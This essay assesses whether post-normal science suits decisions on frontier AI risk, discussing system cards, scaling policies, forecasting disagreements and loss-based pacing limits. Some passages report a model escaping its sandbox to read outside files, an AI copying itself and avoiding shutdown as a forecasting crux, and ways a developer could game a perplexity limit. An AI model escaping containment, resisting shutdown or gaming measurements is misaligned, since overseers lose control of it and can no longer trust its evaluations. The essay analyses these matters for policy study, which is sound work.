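# Post-normal science as a standard for judging evidence on frontier AI risk

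## Post-normal science and the evidence on frontier AI risk

Post-normal science is an approach to using science in policy when facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed it around 1990, mainly with environmental risks in mind. Companies and governments now face a similar task with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and much of the evidence on the gravest risks is partial. *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 Project Syndicate commentary, already called AI "a perfect example" of a post-normal puzzle. The bibliography of *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, the 1993 paper that gave the approach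 its standard form.

### The approach of Funtowicz and Ravetz

*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), a paper on auditing mathematical models, traces post-normal science to a 1990 book by Funtowicz and Ravetz on uncertainty and quality in the numbers used for policy. Their *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993) gives the fullest early statement of the approach.

The "normal" in "post-normal science" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) uses "normal science" for the routine puzzle-solving that researchers do within a shared, unquestioned framework during the long periods between scientific revolutions. Funtowicz and Ravetz write that during normal science, scientists manage uncertainty automatically, leave values unspoken and hear nothing of foundational problems.

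They claimed that policy on risk and the environment had raised problems for which this routine no longer works. The phenomena are new and complex, the baseline data are poor, and untestable computer models often replace theories backed by experiments. The models' inputs may be "guesses collected from experts". Ordinary statistics help little because, as the statistician J. C. Bailar observed in a passage they quote at length, random variation in such problems tends to be small next to the other uncertainties. A confidence interval can therefore be narrow and still be of little use to a decision-maker.

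Funtowicz and Ravetz sorted problems on a diagram with two axes. The horizontal axis is systems uncertainties, meaning uncertainty about how a complex whole behaves rather than about one measurable fact. The vertical axis is decision stakes, meaning all the costs, benefits and value commitments that the affected parties have in a decision. Each axis has three steps instead of a numerical scale, and these steps mark out three zones nested around the point where the axes meet.

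Applied science lies closest to that point, where uncertainty and stakes are both low. The uncertainty is technical. It concerns how exact a measurement is, and researchers manage it with standard instruments and statistical routines. Users judge the results alongside the researchers, because a valid result may not suit the users' purpose. For instance, an average reading for a toxic substance may be adequate for general regulation but hide peaks that harm susceptible groups.

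Professional consultancy, such as the work of doctors and engineers, is the middle zone. These practitioners are uncertain how reliable their theories and information are, so they must use judgement on behalf of a client. Funtowicz and Ravetz regard disagreement among experts in this zone as "inevitable and healthy". A patient can ask for a second opinion without insulting the first doctor, and nobody should expect two safety engineers to reach the same conclusions about the hazards of a complex installation.

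In the outer zone, post-normal science, uncertainty borders on ignorance, or the parties want incompatible things. Applied scientists and consultants still work there, but a broader community sets their problems and evaluates their solutions.

A problem falls in the diagram's outer zone if it is high on either axis. This makes the diagram a looser test than the familiar four-part formula, which lists uncertain facts, disputed values, high stakes and urgency together. Neither axis measures urgency. The choice of test matters in doubtful cases.

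Problems also move between zones. With lead in petrol, a consensus formed that the health hazard was unacceptable while the environmental and epidemiological evidence was still inconclusive. A problem can move in the other direction when a company owns research results that bear on public policy. A question that looks scientifically straightforward can then turn into a dispute over confidentiality and the public's right to know.

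Funtowicz and Ravetz gave sea-level rise as an example of a post-normal problem. Human activity changes the biosphere, which affects the climate, which affects the sea, with interactions and delays of varying length. They called every element of this chain "uncertain in the extreme". Rising seas could threaten harbour cities, alter patterns of settlement and possibly cause mass migration from low-lying districts. Rebuilding and resettlement need a long lead time, so it would be imprudent for governments to wait for firm forecasts before starting.

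From this the authors concluded that a government that asked people for sacrifices on the strength of scientific certainty would fail, because it would have no certainty to offer. The policy would succeed only if people agreed to it. The scientific inputs had become "soft" and the value commitments "hard", the reverse of the usual picture. In a later guide, Funtowicz adds the COVID-19 pandemic as a second case, in which the variants of the virus were uncertain and socially intrusive remedies were disputed.

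Post-normal science has three main prescriptions. The first is to judge scientific information by its quality, meaning its fitness for the decision at hand, and not only by whether it is true. The second is to show openly how the producers of each number arrived at it, using a notation called NUSAP that lists the numeral with its unit, its spread and two qualitative ratings. The third is to open the checking to an extended peer community, which includes everyone with a stake in the issue, whether or not they are experts.

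Funtowicz and Ravetz describe post-normal science as complementary to applied science and professional consultancy. They do not contest the technical expertise of qualified people in their accepted fields, but they question the quality of that work once policy-makers carry it into new settings. Critics have nonetheless accused the approach of relativism, roughly the view that no claim is truer than any other. Kovacic and Funtowicz, in *Post-Normal Science*, reply that it does not reject truth but gives it a more modest place. They also concede that the approach remains relatively marginal, even though the 1993 paper is the most cited in the history of its journal, *Futures*.

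### Four kinds of evidence on AI risk

People who judge the risks of frontier AI rely mainly on capability evaluations, uplift trials, observed incidents and expert forecasts. Much of this evidence reaches the public in system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which the US developer released in September 2026.

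A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, and here the focus is mainly on abilities that could cause serious harm. In an automated evaluation, the model is scored on a fixed task. Other evaluations depend on people. Anthropic had specialists probe Mythos 5.1 for help with biological and chemical weapons and rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could supply). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third chemist gave it 0. That is a wide spread for qualified people assessing the same model, but Funtowicz and Ravetz expected this sort of disagreement in professional consultancy.

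Developers produce most of these evaluations themselves. Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house and also used outside testers, including METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. The company is also the first to act on the results, since it decides whether and how to release the model.

An uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous or related task with and without AI help. It comes closer to what a decision-maker needs to know than testing the model on questions, because a model can answer questions about viruses well and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. It also takes more effort. Developers and their contractors run these trials. Anthropic says it may omit them for models that do not push the frontier, where the result would be unlikely to change its assessment.

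Some studies of people using a model lack the comparison that this definition requires. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates, paired with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Some teams included specialists in plant disease and others only general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the generalists', which Anthropic takes as a sign that generalists using the model had largely closed the gap in expertise. But every team had the model, so there was no group working without it to compare them with. The exercise relied instead on the opinion of the participants, seven of nine of whom thought the task impossible without AI help.

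An observed incident is harm, or behaviour that could lead to harm, seen in an actual model during testing or use. Reports come from developers' own monitoring, outside testers, users and journalists. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity. Incidents can still change a company's overall judgement of risk. In 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

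An expert forecast is a specialist's judgement of how likely something is, or how soon it will happen. Academics, forecasting groups and company researchers all make such forecasts. Legislators particularly need them because they have to prepare for harms that have not yet happened. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, an article for policy-makers, draws on an international scientific assessment to separate risks that already cause harm, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, from risks with only partial evidence. The second group includes loss of control over AI, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and large effects on the labour market. Experts' predictions about these risks differ widely, which the article treats as a reason for governments to get more evidence produced sooner. That is sensible where more research can settle the matter, but Funtowicz and Ravetz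 developed post-normal science for cases where research cannot do so in time.

### From a test score to a release

A safety framework links the evidence to the decision. It is a published document in which a developer names the dangerous abilities it will look for, the level at which each one warrants stronger safeguards or a halt (a dangerous-capability threshold), and the safeguards it intends to use.

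Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed at the time to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the thresholds but separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot promise to follow alone. The policy is voluntary, but according to GovAI, company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act, so regulators now have an interest in the same evidence.

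One threshold in the policy is CB-1 capabilities, which a model has if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic effect. The evaluations of Mythos 5.1 for this threshold included two long tasks that required it to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. On a separate test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221.

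A third test gave a weaker result. The model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, and it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this test meaningfully predicts whether such designs would work in reality, and plans to retire it.

Taking the evidence together, the company concluded that the model may cross the threshold. It found the question difficult to answer "with full confidence" and, as a precaution, treated Mythos 5.1 as if it had crossed. It therefore applied the corresponding safeguards: classifiers that screen exchanges in real time, controls on who may be exempt from them, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model. It then released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards, went to the general public, while Mythos 5.1, with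 looser ones, went only to vetted individuals and organisations. The company kept this division for the next release in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The scores probably mattered less to this decision than the order of events suggests. Anthropic had already treated earlier, generally less capable models as having CB-1 capabilities, so a score of 0.75 would very likely have led to the same safeguards. A score of 0.80 only marks a result worth attention, and the company must still judge whether the model has reached the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an outside commentary on the November system card, describes such judgements as "a function of vibes", in which the company gathers data, the numbers go up, and then it decides. Mowshowitz agreed that the new model had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns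 novel weapons, but wanted to know what number would have counted as reaching it.

Company staff and outside experts do the formal checking in this process. Anthropic's policy also aims to have outside experts review its periodic risk reports. A company that followed Funtowicz and Ravetz would also have to argue that a score of 0.81 on this test is good enough evidence for this decision, publish a rating of how the testers produced the score beside it, and answer questions from people without technical training who would live with the consequences of a mistake. Would that lead to better decisions about AI risk than expert review alone?

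## Whether frontier AI decisions meet the four post-normal conditions

Funtowicz and Ravetz offered their prescriptions for a particular kind of problem, so the case for applying them to frontier AI depends on whether it is one. The policy researcher Maciej Kuziemski wrote in a 2018 commentary for Project Syndicate that AI was a model example. To show how little research had settled, Kuziemski noted that forecasts in 19 major studies of automation ranged from 1.8 million to two billion jobs destroyed worldwide. Scholars also disagreed about what to worry about. Those Kuziemski called "singularitarians" saw a threat to human existence but thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, while "presentists" cared more about fairness, accountability and jobs.

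A range that wide is a sign of ignorance. But Kuziemski applies the claim to everything from hiring software to weapons research and treats the four conditions as if they always occurred together, when some fit frontier AI better than others.

### "Either" and "and"

In Funtowicz and Ravetz's diagram, a problem is post-normal if either axis is high. Their four-part formula joins its conditions with "and", so it requires all four, and the two tests can give different answers.

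If either high uncertainty or high stakes is enough to make a decision post-normal, then releasing any model that might help someone build a weapon would count, however well the testers understood the model. So would certifying an airliner, which engineers and regulators mostly handle well without a public debate over each part of the design. Funtowicz and Ravetz narrow the test a little by adding that the stakes should reflect "conflicting purposes among stakeholders", which may exclude the airliner, since passengers and manufacturers broadly agree that it should fly safely. But few important decisions are free of conflicting purposes, so the test still gives a developer little guidance on when to bring in outsiders.

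The "and" reading has the opposite fault of being too easy for a decision-maker to escape. Suppose a company postpones a model's release because it has serious doubts about the model's abilities. The decision is no longer urgent, so it is no longer post-normal, and the argument for outside review no longer applies even though there is now time to carry it out.

The formula is more workable as a description of the hardest cases, with the requirements of each condition considered separately. When facts are uncertain, decision-makers need an open account of how each number was produced. When values are in dispute, they need to hear from people outside the expert community. Higher stakes call for better evidence, and urgency limits how long anyone can wait for it. Funtowicz and Ravetz did not divide their prescriptions this way, but doing so allows for decisions that need only one of them.

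### Facts, values and an experiment in disagreement

Facts are uncertain in the post-normal sense if informed people still disagree after seeing the same evidence and no feasible study would settle the question before the decision. Ordinary measurement error is not enough. Values are in dispute if people who agreed on all the probabilities would still choose differently.

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, bears on both. The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament had revealed large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters about the main risks to humanity. In April and May 2023, it followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that 22 people took part. The "concerned" group, all domain experts,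 gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 0.12%.

The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. For each crux, they forecast the risk of catastrophe if the event happened and if it did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of the study's data and code, contains these forecasts. One leading crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that one of the strongest cruxes could be expected to narrow the gap by about 5%, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

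An expected change of this kind is an average over both possible answers, so an event that would shift opinion a great deal adds little to it if the participants think the event unlikely. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that capability evaluations will settle the disagreement. Discussion did not settle it either, since neither group moved substantially towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in a passage reproduced on Ethical Psychology, inferred that the disagreement could not come from a lack of information or of contact with opposing views, because the participants had had plenty of both.

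The researchers traced most of the remaining gap to expectations about the more distant future. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often such systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well societies would respond to the danger. These predictions reflected different general outlooks. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group was readier to expect a break with precedent.

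The two groups came much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including large falls in population or well-being, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) featured this finding most prominently. The finding suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing and whether the harm would go as far as extinction.

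All of these disagreements are about facts, but nobody can check those facts before the decisions are due. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, found a similar pattern when it sorted the arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. It attributed the dispute over existential risk mainly to causal premises, especially about how far people can design a complex system rather than watch it emerge, and found no significant disagreement over moral values.

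This is good evidence for the first condition, but the study was small and the researchers had chosen people who disagreed. It also took place in 2023, and some of the near-term facts have become known since. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2025 check on the original tournament, which found that the best forecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to AI benchmark results that later occurred. Both camps had underestimated near-term progress. Research can evidently settle questions about next year's test scores, but the question about 2100 is still open.

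The Forecasting Research Institute's results are weaker evidence about values, because it asked for probabilities, and people can agree on a probability and still want different things done about it. The sceptics' figure, a 0.12% chance of the death of eight billion people, amounts to 9.6 million deaths in expectation, more than enough to justify expensive precautions in most fields. One person might accept that figure and call for strict controls, while another might accept it and think faster medical research worth the risk. A third might give great weight to future generations, whom Funtowicz and Ravetz list among the new stakeholders in such problems. Kuziemski's singularitarians and presentists would likewise rank the harms differently even if they shared every forecast. It is therefore reasonable to treat values as disputed in decisions about frontier AI, though this is inferred from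 the choices people face rather than from any measurement of their values.

The same arithmetic applies to the third condition, high stakes. Even on the sceptics' estimate, the stakes are high for decisions about the most capable models, though not necessarily for a minor update to an existing product.

### Urgency and OpenAI's loss record

A decision is urgent if the chance to act usefully will pass before better evidence arrives. For frontier AI, that depends on how fast the models are improving. In November 2026, the US developer OpenAI published unusual evidence of that pace, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but judged the need for shared safety measures more pressing.

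Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before. For a text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own internal code. As KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports, it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

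Pachocki associates each of these modest-sounding steps with new abilities. After OpenAI switched to the model at 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single company chat thread. He expects further abilities that will change the field to emerge somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and suspects that nobody may be testing for them today.

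*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines, meeting in February 2026, to the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years, leaving ample time for a regulator who needs a year to commission and run an uplift trial. At the new rate, the same fall would take less than five months, and the trial would finish too late.

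The steeper line may be unreliable. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, a possibility that Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions but doubts. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on METR's analysis, raises a less technical objection. It suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and made two years of delayed progress at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. METR's figures cannot rule this out, since they include only a few months of data after the break.

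Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while later stages of training made the models far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss that scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke its trend while two capability indexes did not. To explain this, METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The research group Epoch AI had earlier found a similar conflict. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a speed-up around the arrival of models trained to reason at length, which one of its four metrics did not show at all.

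The growing length of tasks that AI agents can complete is further evidence of urgency. KIberblick also reports METR's estimate of the length of task that agents complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Few studies of human subjects could keep up with that, so the urgency condition probably holds even if gw is right about the loss curve.

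An obvious objection is that AI developers decide how fast to train their models, whereas harbour cities do not decide how fast the sea rises. OpenAI's loss fell because OpenAI spent money and effort to lower it. Pachocki proposes "common limits" on loss, which developers would agree not to cross until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

Developers have some answer to this. A company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a rival, and a joint limit has its own problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI and welcomed shared measures, but noted that loss does not capture what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica infers from Anthropic's post that developers under a limit based on loss would have a reason to push harder on that later training, and could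 use the waiting time to find better methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the resulting stock of unused improvements an overhang. Someone could leak or steal it, or a company could use it all at once when the limit ended. They still favour the limit because they think the months gained probably outweigh the risks of the overhang.

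The force of the objection therefore depends on who is making the decision. Regulators and hospitals don't control the pace of AI, so for them it is a fair reason to act before the evidence is complete. Developers jointly choose that pace, and each sets its own release dates, so a developer cannot cite its timetable as a reason to release a model on thin evidence.

### Splitting the question

The dispute over loss also shows why "frontier AI" is too broad to classify as a whole. Measuring one model's loss on a fixed sample of text is applied science, and anyone with the model and the sample should get the same number. Comparing OpenAI's figure with Anthropic's takes professional judgement, because the companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could make the figures comparable fairly easily with a shared dataset.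 But choosing where to set a common limit is post-normal, because nobody knows which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.70, and developers, their customers and the general public want different things from the limit.

Once someone sets a limit, measurement may stop being routine. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model could be very capable without ever producing the letter Z, yet its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but a company under pressure could find subtler ones, and it might be unclear which counted as cheating.

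Problems can also become more tractable. Funtowicz and Ravetz's standard example is lead in petrol. In their account, a debate of this kind begins in confusion, then positions become clearer and the argument stimulates new research, which makes professionals' work more effective. They warn that some issues never settle, and name dioxin as a "yo-yo risk", whose danger experts keep revising up and down. For such issues, they advise governments to plan around the uncertainty instead of trusting each new expert assessment.

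The article for policy-makers described earlier had placed AI-enabled hacking among the risks with only partial evidence, but by November 2026 officials were reporting attacks that had already happened. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. In Japan, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026), the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month.

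Part of the question can now be answered by counting, but part still needs expert judgement, because the Japanese figure covers all breaches by unauthorised access, whether or not AI was involved. Many people think AI played a role in a large share of them, but only forensic work on individual cases could establish how large. The problem looks even more ordinary in light of the British agency's assessment. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. A company deciding how to protect its network can follow that advice without convening an extended peer community.

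Deciding what to do about the open models is harder. Developers cannot recall a model once others have copied it, and the people who benefit from free access are mostly not the people whose records the attackers steal. Better counts will inform the decision, but they cannot establish how much harm to the victims the benefits would justify. With lead, by contrast, agreement came before the data were conclusive.

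### Objections to the category

Some critics question the need for the term "post-normal". In *From "Finalization" to "Mode 2"*, the sociologist Peter Weingart (1997) asked whether fashionable accounts of a new kind of science, including post-normal science, were "old wine in new bottles". Sociologists had described science under political direction since at least the 1970s, and Weingart thought the changes affected only a limited, policy-related part of research. Funtowicz and Ravetz partly agree. They see a continuity with Galileo, whose astronomy raised questions of religious orthodoxy as well as technique, and they limit their claims to problems that bear on policy. The criticism matters little for AI, because the idea's age does not help a developer that has never opened its evidence to outsiders.

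The physicist Alvin Weinberg has a stronger claim to having had the idea first. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he described questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. A famous example is the genetic effect of very low doses of radiation, which could take eight billion mice to measure conclusively. Much of the evidence on AI risk has the same limitation. If a model raised the yearly chance of a biological attack from, say, one in a thousand to one in five hundred, no feasible uplift trial would detect the difference.

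Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that Weinberg's problems differ from those of applied science only in scale or technical feasibility, which makes them hardly different from professional consultancy. This is unfair to Weinberg, who also counted questions of moral judgement as trans-scientific and thought the public had a right to take part in debating them. The remaining difference is narrower. Weinberg wanted scientists to say where science ends and left the science within that limit to them, whereas Funtowicz and Ravetz would let outsiders question its quality as well. For AI, this is the contentious part of their programme.

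The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) raise a different doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, a sense unrelated to Kuhn's. They see it as a powerful tool that people can keep under control, and expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They consider estimates of existential risk too poorly founded to guide policy, and prefer measures that make society more resilient whatever happens. Against misuse, they mainly favour defences outside the model, such as email filters that stop phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

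Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Funtowicz and Ravetz on uncertain facts than they may appear. They dispute the urgency and the more extreme accounts of the stakes. If they are right, most decisions about frontier AI fail the "and" test, although many would still pass the "either" test. The loss record does not refute them, because they distinguish laboratory progress from real-world adoption, and they would predict the British agency's confidence in ordinary security practice. The speed of the autumn attacks fits their view less well. Procurement rules and safety committees don't slow criminals down, so slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks offers little reassurance about misuse.

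## Judging evidence by its quality when truth is out of reach

Funtowicz and Ravetz argue that when research cannot settle a question in time, decision-makers should judge the evidence by its quality. They say that appealing to truth as the goal of science is then "a distraction, or even a diversion from real tasks."

For Funtowicz and Ravetz, quality depends on context, so the same result can serve one user well and another badly. In their example of product safety, a rare accident may matter less to a manufacturer than to consumers, especially if liability laws are lax. A test that catches only common faults might then satisfy the manufacturer but not consumers, even if everyone agrees that its results are accurate.

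They use the word "distraction" for two reasons. First, a government that waits for the truth is still making a choice. Second, a demand for "sound science" can conceal value judgements that have already shaped the research and the advice. For example, if a company promises to restrict a model as soon as science proves it dangerous, the public bears the risk until then, even though the promise sounds neutral.

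Both are good reasons not to rank evidence by its truth when nobody can tell what is true, but they are not reasons for researchers to stop aiming at truth. Calling truth a "distraction" is therefore too strong.

### Process, product, person and purpose

Quality assurance means checking whether information is good enough for its intended use. Funtowicz and Ravetz list four things to examine: the process that led to a result, the product (the result itself), the person who did the work and the purpose of doing it. They call this the "p-fourth" approach.

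In core science, meaning research driven by curiosity, specialists mainly check the research process. They work from the research report and need enough experience in the field to "read between the lines". In applied science, the product is also checked, and users can judge it without following every step of the research.

The 1993 paper is less explicit about where person and purpose come in. In professional consultancy, each case is different and there are no objective criteria beyond simple competence, so much depends on the individual practitioner. Clients judge the work without technical expertise, much as patients decide whether to trust a surgeon. Purpose enters "in the last resort", with post-normal problems, because the stakeholders want different things from the same research. The person also matters more with these problems than elsewhere, because when methods and results are both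 in doubt, it is reasonable to ask who is offering the reassurance. Each wider kind of work keeps the earlier checks, so a post-normal problem calls for all four checks.

### The relativism objection

If quality depends on context and purpose, a critic may suspect that anyone can declare unwelcome science to be of poor quality. The philosopher Patrick Stokes raised a worry of this kind in a comment on an article by Andrea Saltelli, a statistician who had taken up post-normal science. Applied to post-normal science, the argument has four premises:

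1. Post-normal science encourages people to challenge the authority of science over some practical decisions.
2. People who start by challenging that authority can slip into relativism about reality itself.
3. If relativism were right, scientists would have no special authority, and anyone could dismiss what experts tell them.
4. People who dismiss experts on practical matters do serious harm. Stokes's examples are people who refuse to accept climate change and parents who leave their children exposed to diseases that vaccines prevent.

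Funtowicz and Ravetz would accept the first premise, and the third and fourth are hard to deny. So the argument depends on the second premise and on what kind of slip Stokes had in mind.

The slip is a logical mistake. Calling a forecast too weak to rely on assumes that there is something it could get wrong. Kovacic and Biggeri (2023) make a similar point about COVID-19 in *Post-normal science 30 years on*. They write that the virus's spread and its variants were deeply uncertain, but that this gave nobody "a carte blanche for sloppy science".

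The premise is stronger as a prediction about how people behave. Kovacic and Biggeri themselves see a risk that people will use post-normal ideas disingenuously, much as interested parties have exaggerated or played down scientific uncertainty. Saltelli, in *Why science's crisis should not become a political battling ground*, describes conservatives and corporate interests trying to weaken regulation by pointing to the many published results that fail to replicate. Saltelli replied to Stokes that the best intentions always lend themselves to distortion. That may clear Funtowicz and Ravetz of blame, but a regulator choosing how to judge evidence still has to consider likely misuse. An AI company could easily use the language of quality to dismiss an evaluation it dislikes. One protection is to settle the criteria before anyone sees the result.

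The objection is easiest to test on a question with a definite answer, such as whether a model can complete a given task. Claude Mythos 5.1 has escaped from at least one sandbox, so it can do so, and no stakeholder's perspective changes that. Funtowicz and Ravetz don't dispute such facts, but they write that in post-normal science, facts and values "cannot be realistically separated". Here they can be separated easily. An outsider could accept that the escape happened and still dispute Anthropic's rating of it as low in severity, which is partly a judgement about what matters.

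Failures are harder to interpret. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few attempts. One of these explanations may be right, but the failed test does not show which. A sensible reader would then want to know how hard the testers tried, because the quality of the testing process bears on whether the result reflects the model's true ability.

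### Can quality be defined without truth?

The sociologist Karpinska, who has criticised the idea of a move from truth to quality, argues that the problems Funtowicz and Ravetz describe are typical of traditional science too. If so, quality can hardly be an alternative to truth, because ordinary researchers have always had to judge the quality of evidence for claims they could not yet confirm.

"Fitness for the decision" could mean at least two things. It could mean that the people making the decision are satisfied with the evidence. This definition doesn't refer to truth, but a persuasive forgery would meet it. It could also mean that people who rely on such evidence tend to make decisions that better serve their aims. This second meaning is more plausible, but whether evidence meets it depends on how the world is.

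Evidence can be of high quality for a given purpose even when it is often false. In an invented example, 100 of 2,000 models are dangerous, and a quick test flags 95 of them along with 570 of the 1,900 harmless ones. Six out of seven alarms would be false. Yet the test could be excellent for deciding which models to study more closely, because it would miss only five dangerous ones and let testers set aside about two-thirds of the models.

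So a test can be of high quality for a purpose even if most of its alarms are wrong. But it has that quality only if it really catches 95 dangerous models in 100, which is a claim that can be true or false. Evaluators can judge quality without knowing whether a particular result is true, but explaining what makes the evidence good still requires referring to truth.

For AI evaluations, this means that somebody eventually has to compare the test results with what happened. Anthropic's doubts about its DNA-fragment test are a judgement about quality that depends on a question of truth, whether the designs would work.

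### Companies as judges of their own models

When developers test their own models, each of the four checks has a different weak point. The process check is weak because outsiders depend on what the company chooses to describe. A system card may give the task, the score and some of the method, but outsiders usually can't repeat the test on the same version of the model under the same conditions. The product check has a difficulty similar to the one with rare accidents, since a score that is good enough for the company's release decision may leave out what a hospital or a water company needs to know about attacks on its own systems.

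The check on persons raises the question of conflicts of interest. Funtowicz and Ravetz distinguish the consultant, who serves a client, from the "expert", an employee whose role is defined by the employer's interest. The same person can be a respected researcher, an adviser and an employee at once, which may confuse the audience and even that person. They stress that asking about these conflicts does not impugn anyone's integrity. A company biologist may grade a model's answers honestly, but the employer still decides which answers to collect and when to stop.

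Moving evaluation to outside organisations helps, but people move between those organisations and AI developers. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before each worked on safety at OpenAI. Such moves spread scarce skills, but they also mean that an evaluator may be checking the work of a former colleague or a future employer.

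Purpose is the hardest to check from outside because companies decide it early. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how the planning stage determines which impacts are emphasized, which stakeholders take part and how much risk is acceptable. If a developer decides at that stage not to study a harm, even a flawless evaluation of biological risk won't show how serious that harm is.

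When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that follows the restructuring, the most important one requires directors to consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security. This rule is unusually direct about the purpose directors must serve, but outsiders will struggle to enforce it because a director who delays or approves a release for commercial reasons can usually give a mission-related reason instead.

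### Corporate know-how and the Hugging Face breach

Funtowicz and Ravetz briefly discuss "corporate know-how", research results that a company or agency keeps as its own property. They argue that confidentiality can turn a simple technical question into a public dispute, and that the people with a claim to check the work may then include investigative journalists, lawyers and pressure groups.

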